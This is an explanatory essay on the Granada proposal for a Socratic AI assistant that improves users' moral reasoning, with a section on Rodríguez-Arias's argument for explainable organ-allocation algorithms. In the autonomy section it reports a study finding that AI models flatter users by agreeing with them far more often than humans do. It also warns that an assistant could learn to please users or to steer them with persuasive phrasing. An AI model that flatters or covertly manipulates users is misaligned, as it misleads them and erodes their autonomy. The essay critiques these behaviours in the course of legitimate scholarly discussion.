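# David Rodríguez-Arias and the Granada proposal for a Socratic AI assistant in moral enhancement

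## Who proposed a Socratic AI for moral enhancement, and how is David Rodríguez-Arias connected to it?

Moral enhancement is the deliberate use of technology to improve people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Its biomedical form, moral bioenhancement, acts on the body, using drugs or brain stimulation to make a person more trusting or less aggressive, for example. Some philosophers would rather use artificial moral advisors, AI systems that help people make moral decisions by giving advice or asking questions. The Socratic assistant is an advisor that would question users about their reasons for a moral view and leave the decision to them. Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, and Jan Deckers, who teaches at Newcastle University's medical school, set out the idea in the journal *Neuroethics*, online in February 2019 and in print in 2020.

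David Rodríguez-Arias is a bioethicist in Lara's department, but he did not propose the Socratic AI. His work on AI concerns medicine, mainly whether a health system may use an algorithm that nobody can explain to help decide who gets an organ. He is connected to the Socratic work through colleagues, chiefly Jon Rueda, a member of the Socratic projects and the first author of Rodríguez-Arias's main paper on AI.

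### From biotechnology to AI

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, begin by observing that lying, racism and murder persist despite traditional methods of moral enhancement such as religion and education. They think part of the reason is biological, and cite experiments in which identical twins resembled each other closely in altruism while fraternal twins did not. Advocates of bioenhancement concluded that the remedy should be biological too, and proposed interventions such as the hormone oxytocin, serotonin, magnetic stimulation of the brain, and neurofeedback, which trains people to regulate their own brain activity. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu even called for compulsory interventions, arguing that a morality that evolved for a very different society cannot cope with the dangers of this one.

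Critics worry about side effects on health and threats to autonomy and personal identity. They also worry that if enhancement is optional, those who decline it can exploit those who accept. Lara and Deckers also object to the whole approach because morality involves more than motivation. Someone who becomes more trusting will also trust the untrustworthy. To act well, a person has to interpret the situation, deliberate and have reasons, and oxytocin supplies none of these. This seems right as far as it goes, but an assistant that improves only a person's reasoning may have the opposite problem, leaving them knowing what is right and not doing it. Lara and Deckers discuss this objection too.

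The group initially wanted to combine bioenhancement with what it called "moral info-enhancement". The University of Granada's page for its first project, BIOethAI+ (2017–2019), led by Lara, describes AI as a supplement to biotechnology. Drugs and devices work differently from person to person and can backfire, and the team conjectured that better knowledge and deliberation might make up for this. In 2017 Lara spent time at Newcastle as a visiting researcher. In the introduction to their edited volume on AI ethics, Lara and Deckers later recalled that they both already saw significant problems with biotechnological enhancement, and that the idea of the assistant came out of this collaboration. By the time they submitted the article in October 2018, they considered AI the preferable alternative.

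The University of Granada page for the second project, EthAI+ (2020–2023), gives the conclusion of the earlier research: changing behaviour through biology, without an active and autonomous role for the person, can never amount to proper moral enhancement. This claim is stronger than the article's complaint about risk, controversy and oversimplification. It also rules out much AI-based enhancement, because a machine that gives moral verdicts leaves its user as passive as a pill does. The project therefore departed from proposals that give the system the leading role. Its basic objective was to find out whether a Socratic assistant is technically and ethically feasible.

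The members of the Granada projects do not share a single doctrine. Savulescu, who co-wrote the case for compulsory bioenhancement, is listed as a member of all three projects. He also co-wrote two of the proposals for AI advisors that Lara and Deckers criticise.

Lara alone wrote the 2021 sequel, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, presenting an expanded version of the design called SocrAI and arguing that such an assistant might improve people morally even better than a human teacher could. Blanca Rodríguez-López, a philosopher at the Complutense University of Madrid, co-wrote two papers on the subject. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) ask whether there are moral experts at all, whether people have ethical reasons to follow their advice, and whether a machine could count as one. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of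 autonomy*, Lara, whose full surname is Lara Sánchez, and Rodríguez-López (2024) discuss whether an assistant may steer its user.

Lara and Rodríguez-López lead the third project, AutAI (2023–2026). According to the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, it studies how AI affects human autonomy in general, using recommender systems, social robots and virtual reality as test cases, so the Socratic assistant is no longer the programme's main focus. Nobody had turned the assistant into a commercial product when Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* appeared, although the interviewee said some companies had contacted Lara about it.

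### Rodríguez-Arias and his work on AI

Rodríguez-Arias received his doctorate from Salamanca in 2008 with a thesis on brain death and organ transplants, according to the University of Granada's *David Rodriguez Arias Vailhen*. He is now a full professor of bioethics at Granada. According to a biographical note, *David Rodriguez-Arias*, he is also vice-director of FiloLab, the university's philosophy research unit, and leads INEDyTO, an interdisciplinary group that works on end-of-life care, the determination of death and organ transplantation.

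None of the papers found on the Socratic assistant names Rodríguez-Arias as an author. The university's pages for BIOethAI+, EthAI+ and AutAI do not list him among their members.

David Rodríguez-Arias and Blanca Rodríguez-López have similar surnames but are different people, and they have worked together. Two papers from 2020, one of them on how people use the words "killing" and "letting die", appear both in his publication record and in the University of Granada's *Publicaciones en las que colabora con Blanca Rodríguez López*. His University of Granada list also contains a 2022 article on the ethics of health nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people predictably without removing options. This article is probably the closest his work comes to the subject of the Socratic papers.

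Two papers he co-authored from 2023 deal more directly with new technology. One assesses biases in AI systems that health services and others used during the COVID-19 pandemic, and ways to reduce them. The other reports the attitudes of Spanish rehabilitation professionals to brain-computer interfaces, devices that let brain signals control a machine. His most substantial argument about AI concerns organs and appears in a paper from December 2022.

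### "Just" accuracy and the allocation of livers

*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to the philosopher Alex John London. Rodríguez-Arias is the last of its six authors. Rueda had given talks on the argument in 2021, which EthAI+ counts among its activities, but a separate project on bias in COVID-19 algorithms funded the paper.

London had argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more in medical AI than explainability, the possibility of knowing how and why an algorithm reached a given output. Accuracy here means good performance at diagnosis or prognosis. Rueda and colleagues mention two measures of it. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of the system's positive findings that are correct, and recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of real cases that it finds, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.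 London noted that doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without a full account of how they work, and that evidence of benefit justified their use. On this view, demanding explanations from a neural network would hold it to a standard that medicine does not meet elsewhere, and might harm patients if the explainable model predicts less well.

Rueda and colleagues concede that medical knowledge is full of gaps. Their objection is limited to decisions about allocating scarce resources, where the comparison with lithium does look weak. One patient's prescription takes nothing from anyone else, but giving a liver to one candidate means withholding it from another, who may die.

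The argument then depends on what makes an allocation just. If only results count, as utilitarians hold, accuracy matters most, because better predictions get more life out of each organ. If the process also counts, accuracy is not enough. The authors draw on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who holds that a fair process for setting health care priorities needs transparency, public reasons and a way to revise decisions. An opaque algorithm makes it hard to check whether a morally irrelevant factor affected the ranking, or to trace who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. They therefore call explainability "an indispensable requirement of procedural fairness". They also want to preserve accuracy. Using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, they recommend judging "comprehensive outcomes", meaning results together with the processes that produced them, and they note that some medical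 systems already do well on both.

For two decades, most countries have given priority for liver transplants to the patients at greatest risk of dying on the waiting list. Doctors estimate that risk with MELD, a score based on three measurements from the recipient's blood: creatinine, bilirubin and a clotting ratio. MELD includes no information about the donor, which has become a problem as surgeons accept more organs in poor condition. A patient with good prospects who receives a poor organ will probably need a second transplant, while a good organ given to a patient with poor prospects may still be working when the patient dies. The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit System therefore uses 28 variables, 7 from the donor and 21 from the recipient. It is harder to follow than MELD, but each variable has a linear relation to the result, so one can still see how much each one counts.

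This is no longer possible with neural networks that predict death within 90 days of a transplant. They pick up nonlinear relations and match organs to recipients more accurately, but they cannot show how much each input counted. Even if designers leave out a patient's occupation, ethnicity or place of residence, a combination of clinical variables may still carry the same information into the ranking, and removing those variables too would make the predictions worse. So a patient might drop down the list, without anyone knowing, for a reason that nobody would defend in public.

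The paper's recommendations are milder than its thesis. It allows opaque algorithms in some circumstances, such as when three livers are available for three compatible candidates. Nobody goes without, so accuracy may come first. The paper stresses that a prediction is not yet a decision, and that humans and institutions should make the decision. It also says that a hospital that cannot explain the algorithm should explain why it adopted it and which ethical criteria guided the distribution. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "indispensable". If good explanations from the institution can make an opaque prediction acceptable, then fairness requires a justified decision, and an explainable model is one way to reach it.

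Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that the public may not share their priorities. Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people value interpretability but tend to sacrifice it for accuracy when scarce medical treatments are at stake. In a 2021 study with citizens' juries, most jurors also favored accuracy for kidney transplants, though they put explainability first in other fields such as criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that a referendum cannot settle an ethical dispute. That is true, but they also argue that opacity could undermine trust in the transplant system, and these findings count against that argument.

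Blackman and Veerapen give the most direct reply so far in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025). They reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They quote *"Just" accuracy?* and object that defenders of explainability often treat an opaque system as if it decided alone. They argue that if a human makes the allocation with the algorithm's help, the patient can still understand and appeal the decision. They add that biased data distort explainable systems just as much.

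The first objection only partly applies to Rueda and colleagues, who themselves separate prediction from decision. It also relies heavily on human judgment. Elsewhere in their review, Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use it to doubt that explanations help clinicians catch errors, but it gives no more reason to expect a clinician with only an unexplained ranking to catch them.

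Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that the best explainable algorithm can at most equal the best algorithm overall, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms. This is true of the two classes, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. A hospital has to choose among the systems that exist, and the explainable one may be as good as the others.

Specialists in transplant ethics have been more receptive. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, cites the paper to support the view that allocation requires more explainability, even if some accuracy is lost. Primc thinks an opaque model may be more acceptable when a patient is deciding whether to accept an organ offer and consents to the model's use. Primc also raises a difficulty that the 2022 paper does not treat separately, which is that a tool may explain each patient's predicted survival without making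 clear why one patient ranks above another. For now, the dispute is mostly about future use, since machine-learning tools for transplantation remain largely at the research or pilot stage. In the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) likewise find relatively few AI applications in routine practice.

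Rueda and colleagues do not mention the Socratic assistant, so any comparison with it comes from outside their paper. Like Lara and Deckers, they deny that a good result is enough and care about the reasoning behind it. But in organ allocation the institution that uses the machine owes the patient reasons, while the Socratic assistant tests reasons that the user gives. The grounds for caring about reasoning also differ, because a patient who loses a liver to someone else has a complaint of justice, while a person who takes good moral advice without understanding it may have wronged nobody. One could therefore accept everything in *"Just" accuracy?* and still see no need for a Socratic assistant.

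## How would the assistant work, and can it be morally neutral?

Lara and Deckers classify proposals for using AI to make people more moral by who does the moral thinking. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes the moral decision and people carry it out. In auxiliary enhancement, users supply their values, the machine recommends an action based on them, and users decide whether to follow the recommendation. In Socratic enhancement, users work out the answer themselves while the machine questions their reasoning.

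The philosopher Eric Dietrich made the most extreme exhaustive proposal in 2001. He argued that evolution has made humans too selfish to become very moral, and that humanity ought to build ethical robots and then die out. Milder versions would have machines overrule or correct human decisions. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which ethical theory such a machine should follow. They cite MIT's Moral Machine project, which asked more than two million people about dilemmas facing driverless cars and found that moral judgements varied significantly between cultures. They also fear that moral progress would stop because the machine would preserve the values of its time. A machine built in the nineteenth century, for example, would have preserved that era's views on slavery and women.

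They also doubt that a computer can make moral judgements at all, because it relies on parameters that someone specified in advance. In their example, a man is about to boil some unknown animals that look like mussels when the animals speak to him. The surprise might stop him, but they think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels. This objection is less convincing now, because a current language model told about talking mussels would probably take their speech into account. However, they also consider emotional sensitivity necessary for moral judgement, and it is unclear whether a model could have that.

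The advisor that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015 is an example of auxiliary enhancement. The user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. Lara and Deckers object that users need not understand how the recommendation follows from their values, so they may reason no better without the system. The system also does not assess whether the values are good. The terms overlap a little, because Lara and Deckers call their own assistant auxiliary too, meaning that the user keeps the final decision.

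### What the assistant would do

A conversation with the Socratic assistant starts with the user's tentative answer to a moral problem. The assistant tests that answer with questions, and the user defends or revises it. An early model for this was a multimedia program about Dax Cowart, a burn victim who wanted doctors to stop his treatment. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked the user to decide whether to grant his wish. Lara and Deckers want something similar for any dilemma and give their assistant six functions.

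The assistant would check the facts behind a judgement against large databases and ask the user to revise claims that the evidence contradicts. It would clarify concepts, warning the user that words such as "death", "guilt" or "person" have several meanings. It would check the logic of an argument by formalising it or comparing it with common fallacies. As part of this, it would check whether the user's judgements are consistent with each other. For example, someone who defends one action because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the effect on happiness, would have to name a further criterion that reconciles the two.

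The fourth function is a test of ethical plausibility. The assistant would tell the user about the main positions in normative ethics and about the common-sense or legal view, because pure logic can lead to absurd conclusions. It should not favour common sense, but it should prompt people who depart far from it to think more carefully. The fifth function is to warn users when sensors detect conditions that impair judgement, such as hunger, lack of sleep, heat or noise. Finally, once the user has made a decision, the assistant would advise on how to carry it out, much as clinical software helps doctors choose a treatment.

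*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves open what patterns of reasoning the machine should follow. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) suggests using argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. One such template is "in circumstances S, action A will achieve goal G and so promote value V". The machine can ask any of the sixteen critical questions that go with it, such as whether S is really the case or whether A damages some other value.

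Galatolo and colleagues offer a more formal account. The model takes a description q of a moral problem and identifies the relevant actions and their probable consequences. It then turns an abstract value v, such as loyalty, into a precept p for that situation, written ψ(q, v) = p, and checks each action's consequences against the precepts. The function ψ is partial, so some values yield no precept in some situations. This account is easier to program than a list of six functions, but somebody has to choose the values it uses.

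### SocrAI and the technology behind it

SocrAI, as Lara describes it in the 2021 paper, would be a conversational program without a robot body and with a hybrid design. Its programmers would specify the standards of good reasoning from the top down, and it would learn from the bottom up, through experience, how to apply them and how to hold a conversation. It might learn, for instance, that users become more precise if it follows their inaccurate arguments to the end instead of correcting them. Lara expects few conflicts between the standards, and sees no danger that a machine that only seeks better arguments will learn to recommend something wrong. The second claim seems hasty, because what a system learns depends on what counts as success in its training, and users may rate a conversation highly for making them feel that they were right.

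The paper also adds virtual reality, which would let users enter a simulated scene as someone affected by their decision. The aim is cognitive empathy, the ability to imagine what someone else thinks and feels, without necessarily wanting to help them. The paper also sets a stricter standard of neutrality. Lara and Deckers had suggested that users would trust an assistant more if its language matched their personality and emotional state. Lara now rejects such techniques, along with any human or animal appearance, because emotional attachment could make users easier to manipulate.

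Both papers predate today's chatbots. The first described a voice assistant connected to databases and to sensors on the user's body and surroundings. The second modeled its assistant on IBM's Project Debater, which searched legal and academic databases for arguments, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lara still thought virtual assistants conversed slowly and missed much of what people imply.

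That obstacle has largely gone, because anyone can now instruct a chatbot to ask questions and withhold answers. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave this Socratic role to five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3, and compared it with three other roles on six dilemmas. They scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities. The Socratic role had the highest average, 5.95. It did best at supporting autonomy, guiding thought and staying neutral, but did badly at recognising emotions. A "virtue exemplar", which combined questions with sympathy and analysis, came first once the researchers penalised uneven scores. The researchers scripted the user's side of each conversation, with three turns per dilemma, so they showed that a model can play Socrates briefly but did not measure whether anyone reasons better afterwards.

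The quality of the models' reasoning is less certain than their fluency. Galatolo and colleagues tested open models in 2025 and found persistent weaknesses in abductive moral reasoning, which looks for the best explanation or interpretation instead of deducing a conclusion. Newer models may well do better. A chatbot also lacks the sensors, so it has no information about how a user slept unless the user mentions it or connects a device.

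### A worked example

Suppose a nurse, Elena, learns that her colleague Tom gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. Tom says the patient is fine and asks her to keep quiet. The assistant first asks Elena what she thinks she should do. She is inclined to say nothing, because the patient came to no harm and reporting a friend would be disloyal.

The assistant first asks about empirical support: "How do you know that the patient is all right, and what happens here to people who make honest mistakes?" Elena realises that she has only Tom's word that the patient is all right. She looks up how her hospital handles honest mistakes and finds that it rarely punishes anyone. The assistant then asks her to clarify a concept: "What do you mean by disloyal? Would you be breaking a promise, or harming Tom?" She has promised nothing, so she must mean harm. Next, the assistant checks her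 logic: "Last month you thought that a doctor should report a similar mistake. What is different now?" Elena answers that Tom is her friend.

The assistant tests ethical plausibility by telling Elena that hospitals generally expect staff to report errors even when no harm follows, that a utilitarian would think of future patients, and that some philosophers believe in special duties to friends. It then asks, "How would you answer the people who disagree with you?" It also points out a personal limitation, saying, "You have just worked twelve hours. Do you have to settle this tonight?" Elena sleeps on it and decides to give Tom until noon to report the error himself. If he doesn't, she will report it. The assistant advises on execution only after she has decided, by asking whether she wants to see the reporting form and plan what to say to him.

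An auxiliary advisor would already have Elena's ranking of values. It would tell her to report the error now if she had put patient safety first, but might suggest a private word with Tom if she had put loyalty first. She would have an answer in seconds, without asking what loyalty means or whether friendship makes a difference. The quick answer could also be the better one, because a patient who has had a double dose may be going unchecked while Elena sleeps on her decision. A Socratic assistant would need a way to recognise urgent questions.

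### Where moral standards come in

Lara would call the assistant neutral because it never tells Elena what to do. He distinguishes substantive values, such as a principle of justice, from procedural ones, such as being consistent, precise and well informed. SocrAI would hold users only to procedural values. This procedural neutrality means it would judge how people reason without favouring any moral conclusion.

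Several of its tests go further than that. The plausibility check gives extra work to people who depart from common sense. In a slave-owning society, an abolitionist would have to answer a question that a slave owner would not. This is awkward for writers who accuse exhaustive machines of blocking moral progress, but they could fix it by having the assistant challenge conventional answers just as hard. The demand for one criterion behind all of a person's judgements is harder to fix. It suits utilitarians, but pluralists such as W. D. Ross think people have several basic duties and no master rule for weighing them.

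In the 2021 paper, Lara also holds that moral values need a justification from an impersonal standpoint, one that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many philosophers agree, but this is a moral view, not a rule of logic. Elena may think she simply owes Tom more than she owes a stranger, and that this needs no impersonal justification.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support the Socratic design but note that a pointed question can assert a moral claim, as when an advisor asks whether you are *sure* that you want steak instead of a vegan pizza. A sample dialogue that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues wrote for an imagined assistant shows how easily this happens. A user wants to ban abortion, and the assistant asks about a woman's right to choose. Later, when asked for evidence of both good and bad consequences, it supplies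 studies that may be sound but all support the same side, linking this right to lower poverty in developing countries.

The high neutrality score that Wu and colleagues report does not settle whether the assistant can be morally neutral. A model scores well on their scale by declining to give its own opinion, which the Socratic role required it to do. On another scale, their example of a good challenge is to ask a hesitant whistleblower what silence might do to their "professional integrity", which is a fair question but leans towards reporting.

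A language model also has moral leanings. Lara wrote that GPT-3 did not need pre-training on a large body of text, but OpenAI did pre-train it that way, and such models learn opinions as well as grammar from the text. Galatolo and colleagues cite research by Rao and others that found that most language models align with predominantly Western moral principles. Instructing a model to ask questions does not remove these leanings, which can still affect which questions it asks.

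### Several mentors instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think neutrality is the wrong aim. The real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They doubt that general rules of reasoning can amount to practical wisdom, and quote the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who thought a moral theory must be inadequate if any clever adolescent can apply it. In their view, moral progress has come from people arguing for positions they actually hold. They compare this to science, where each researcher favours a hypothesis and the community exposes the biases.

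Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose a collection of AI mentors, each trained in a particular wisdom tradition. A virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, for example, could debate with the user and one another. Elena might hear a Confucian mentor on what colleagues owe each other and a Stoic on how much of Tom's reaction she can control. Developers could add mentors one at a time, and the technology is plausible. Volkman and Gabriels mention a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of Daniel Dennett, whose output experts on Dennett often mistook for his own writing. They admit that so many competing voices could make moral improvement harder, but say that philosophers are supposed to make things harder.

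The great advantage of this plan is that users can see each mentor's bias. A user who knows that a Stoic is speaking can allow for it, which is difficult with an assistant that claims to have no position. But somebody still has to decide which traditions to include and who speaks for each. Volkman and Gabriels also rely on tolerance and mutual respect to govern the debate, and some traditions have placed little value on either. Users may consult only the mentor they already agree with. When the mentors disagree, someone has to compare their arguments, and SocrAI's questions about facts, concepts and logic would help.

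### Values that users cannot state

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Alberto Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) also object that existing proposals treat a person's values as stable and available to introspection. They argue that experience and choices keep changing what people value, and that people often discover their values only by looking at what they have done. Giubilini and his co-author Savulescu had earlier proposed an auxiliary advisor that starts from values the user has chosen, so they are criticising their own work too.

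Only half of this objection is convincing against the Socratic assistant. Lara and Deckers expect users' values to change during the dialogue, and count this as an advantage over auxiliary designs. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* even cites the changeability of values as a reason for advisors to encourage reflection instead of giving verdicts. The point about hidden values is stronger, because the assistant relies mainly on what users say about themselves, which may be wrong.

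Giubilini and colleagues add that an emphasis on logical rigour may favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leave too little room for emotion. This objection seems less serious, because someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes can still want those attitudes to be coherent and based on facts.

Their alternative is iSAGE, a language model that would learn from a person's own writings, conversations, answers to questionnaires and, with permission, records of behaviour. It would show users what their past choices suggest about their priorities, along with the evidence and a confidence level. In their example, Alex cares about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, and suggests that career and success now matter more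 to her relative to family and loyalty. Alex can then consider whether she wants to become that kind of person.

But behaviour is ambiguous. Alex may work long hours because she needs the money, perhaps to support the family she is neglecting. Her calendar doesn't show her reasons, so the obvious next step is to ask her. The two designs would therefore work well together, with iSAGE finding the discrepancy and a Socratic assistant asking about it. iSAGE remains a theoretical proposal, and Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge problems with it, including risks to privacy, self-fulfilling predictions, and the possibility of discouraging users who fall short of their ideals.

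### How far procedural criteria can go

Lara anticipates the worry that a neutral assistant would only help people argue better for whatever they already believe. He replies that consistency, precise concepts and accurate facts are more demanding requirements than they seem, and that many widely accepted moral positions would not meet them. He accepts that several incompatible views might still do so, and wants the assistant to present as wide a range of these as possible, because having defensible options to choose between lets people exercise their autonomy.

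This is a good answer where bad values depend on mistakes. Racists have often relied on false claims about biology, for example, and someone who gives up those claims may give up the racism too. But a view can be clear, consistent, well informed and cruel. Galatolo and colleagues mention the principle of maximising the suffering of others, which breaks no rule of logic and requires no factual error. Lara can exclude it by insisting on equal consideration for everyone's interests, but then his assistant takes a moral position, which also requires Elena to justify her loyalty to Tom. If he drops that requirement, the assistant is more neutral but cannot object to a consistent sadist. Volkman and Gabriels describe a similar dilemma for auxiliary enhancement, where an advisor either respects the user's values and improves little, or promotes better ones and starts to dictate.

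Equal consideration is probably worth keeping, even if it means making a more modest claim about neutrality. The assistant can still start without a preferred answer for Elena and test any answer she gives with equal rigor. It can also be open about its standards. Lara already wants users to be able to interrupt the dialogue and ask where its data come from. If they could also ask which moral assumption lies behind a question, Elena could find out why the assistant expects her to treat Tom like any other colleague, and could challenge that reasoning.

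## Does the assistant protect the user's autonomy or create dependence?

Lara wants the assistant to be neutral because he thinks moral enhancement must increase autonomy, a person's capacity to decide by reflecting on their own reasons and values. He uses this requirement to reject rival technologies and to defend his own. But people can come to depend on a machine that asks questions, just as they can on one that answers them.

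### Lara's argument from autonomy

The philosopher John Harris had complained that making people good by biological means takes away their freedom to do wrong. Lara does not rely on this complaint. He sides with Savulescu and Persson, who imagine a "God Machine" that lets people act freely unless this would cause great harm or injustice. They argue that people would still act freely under it, though with fewer options. What matters to Lara is self-determination. People must endorse their values after thinking about them, and they need enough confidence and self-control to act on them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

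1. Moral enhancement has to increase people's capacity for self-determination.
2. People increase this capacity only by taking an active part in the process and reflecting on their values and decisions.
3. Bioenhancement changes people's motives without going through their reasoning, so it leaves them passive.
4. AI that makes decisions, steers people or recommends actions does the reflecting for them, so it leaves them largely passive too.
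5. Therefore neither bioenhancement nor answer-giving AI is genuine moral enhancement.
6. An assistant that only asks questions makes its users do the reflecting and does not supply their values.
7. With practice, users learn to reflect well without the assistant.
8. Therefore such an assistant can enhance people morally.

Lara objects to bioenhancement even when people consent to it. Someone in therapy or education can notice a change as it happens, decide whether they want it, and stop or accept only part of it. A drug that makes people more altruistic doesn't let them do this. Its effects may also be too sudden to fit into the story they tell about their own lives. Lara cites research on patients who felt alienated from themselves after deep brain stimulation.

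Lara thinks auxiliary advisors fail because, as he and Deckers had already argued, users can follow the recommendations without understanding them. He also thinks that people who believe a reliable computer has endorsed their decision will be even less willing to reconsider their values.

Defenders of bioenhancement could deny that enhancement has to increase autonomy, or say that some loss of autonomy is acceptable in exchange for better behaviour. Lara mentions this trade-off but does not assess it, and argues only that AI might bring the benefits without the loss. This is a gap in the argument, but pursuing it soon leads to a dispute about the word "enhancement", which would matter little to people whose lives were saved by a pill that prevented murders.

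Critics would do better to attack the claim that users learn to reflect well without the assistant, because if that claim is false, the assistant fails even if the rest of the argument is true. Lara calls this result "foreseeable" but gives no evidence for it. A person could answer hundreds of the assistant's questions sincerely and still think no better without it.

### A machine or a human teacher

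If questioning improves people, a human could do it too, so Lara compares SocrAI with a trained philosopher who has access to the same databases and tries to be just as neutral. He thinks the machine would be the better teacher in most respects because it processes information faster, doesn't get tired, can monitor the user's condition, and is available at any hour and in many languages. He conceded in 2021 that the human would converse better and that the machine might at first cost too much for many people, but today's chatbots have largely removed both disadvantages.

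Lara also expects the machine to be more neutral than human teachers, because it lacks the emotions that bias them. This holds only if nobody manipulates the machine and its designers limit it to training intellectual abilities and avoid any appearance or manner that invites attachment. He admits that such a cold teacher might put people off, but thinks they would get used to it, as they did to shopping online. Violent, irritable or shy people might even find it easier to deal with than a human.

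But the absence of emotions does not guarantee neutrality. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* cites a study of 11 leading models in which AI agreed with users about 50% more often than humans did. People who received the flattering replies trusted them more and came back for more. This tendency to agree would be an especially serious bias in a Socratic teacher.

Neither teacher is an obvious source of motivation, since both work only on reasoning. Lara replies that a convincing argument can itself make people want to act, especially when they have reached the conclusion by their own effort. He thinks the machine has an advantage because people regard machines as reliable and will take its observations more seriously, provided they can stop the dialogue and ask for its sources. This is hard to reconcile with his criticism of auxiliary advisors, where he expected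 people to reflect less because they trusted a supposedly reliable computer. The same trust could lead users to accept whatever a question seems to imply.

Some people put up with Socratic questioning because they enjoy inquiring with others. Lara concedes, though only in passing, that a machine can hardly match a human in this. Users would have to value the assistant for its help, as they value a midwife. Many will find its objections unpleasant, and he accepts that only those who already see some point in examining their lives will persist. This is a large concession, because the people who never question themselves may have the most to gain.

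### Nudging people to reflect

A designer might use nudges to try to keep users engaged or make them more thoughtful. In 2021 Lara objected to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts because they bypass people's capacity to deliberate. In a later, more permissive paper, he and Rodríguez-López point out that someone who takes whatever is nearest in a cafeteria is equally autonomous whether a designer put fruit there or it was there by chance. They conclude that the danger is manipulation, and that a nudge does not threaten autonomy merely by avoiding reflection.

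This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that bioenhancement bypasses reasoning. Lara could answer that enhancement has to increase autonomy, whereas a nudge may leave it unchanged.

To avoid being manipulative, a nudge must not impose aims foreign to the user, must be easy to resist, and must have a purpose that an attentive user can see. Announcing the nudge publicly is not enough to meet the last condition. A government could openly declare that it will use subliminal advertising to promote toothbrushing, and citizens would still be unable to tell when it was doing so or for what purpose. But users don't need to understand the algorithm behind a nudge. If a health app shows a sad face when they miss a target they set themselves, the meaning is clear enough.

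The paper accepts nudges that simply inform, such as a colored traffic light that shows whether the user is in a fit state to decide. It also accepts some that use an automatic reaction to make people think. For example, most of us want to appear consistent, so the assistant may remind users of something they said earlier that conflicts with their present view. It reminded Elena, the nurse in the earlier example, that she had wanted a doctor to report a similar mistake.

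The paper rejects wording that quietly pushes users towards doubt, even though the assistant is supposed to encourage doubt. Users would notice such wording, if at all, only after it had affected their answer and perhaps the direction of the argument. The principle is right but difficult to apply, because every question has some framing. "How do you know that the patient is all right?" invites more doubt than "What makes you confident that the patient is all right?", and the assistant has to choose one. Designers can avoid choosing phrases for their hidden effect, but it is harder to stop a language model from learning persuasive phrases in training.

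Lara and Rodríguez-López are less strict about motivation. Their assistant could remind users of past commitments, tell them how much they have improved, and compare their results with other people's when the comparison is favourable. They admit that some users will find such nudges harder to resist than others, and that designers would have to study the user's psychology first. But that study would also reveal which nudges a user cannot resist. The comparisons seem especially doubtful, because hearing only favourable ones gives users a false picture of themselves, and it is odd for a moral teacher to encourage pride in being more moral than others.

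Steering someone towards reflection may well promote their autonomy, if autonomy consists in deciding reflectively, but it can do so without respecting that autonomy. A person who has thought a matter through, or has made a promise, may have good reason not to reopen the question. Lara and Rodríguez-López themselves say that autonomous people do not deliberate about everything, because they need their attention for what matters to them. Steering therefore seems respectful when users have asked for it, can see it happening and can stop it on a particular question. An assistant that kept asking Elena to reconsider after she had made up her mind would be pestering her.

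### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Even an assistant that doesn't manipulate its users might leave them less capable. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skills through lack of practice when a machine does the work. It often results from overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. Landes and colleagues compare this to relying on satellite navigation, which can cause people who constantly follow directions to lose their sense of orientation. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter much if one gains more useful skills. They think moral skills are different because these are part of being human, and no skill at cooking or driving could make up for losing them.

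Their remedy depends on distinguishing two ways of learning from others. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window so that she sees it for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but if he tells her, her knowledge depends on his reliability. An "authority machine" gives users moral advice to follow, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about.

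Landes and colleagues give three reasons not to defer to others on moral matters. People who know that an action is wrong without understanding why will struggle with unfamiliar cases. People who never use their own judgement leave others to do the community's moral thinking, and may follow an authority that is mistaken. Finally, virtue needs practice, which merely following advice does not provide.

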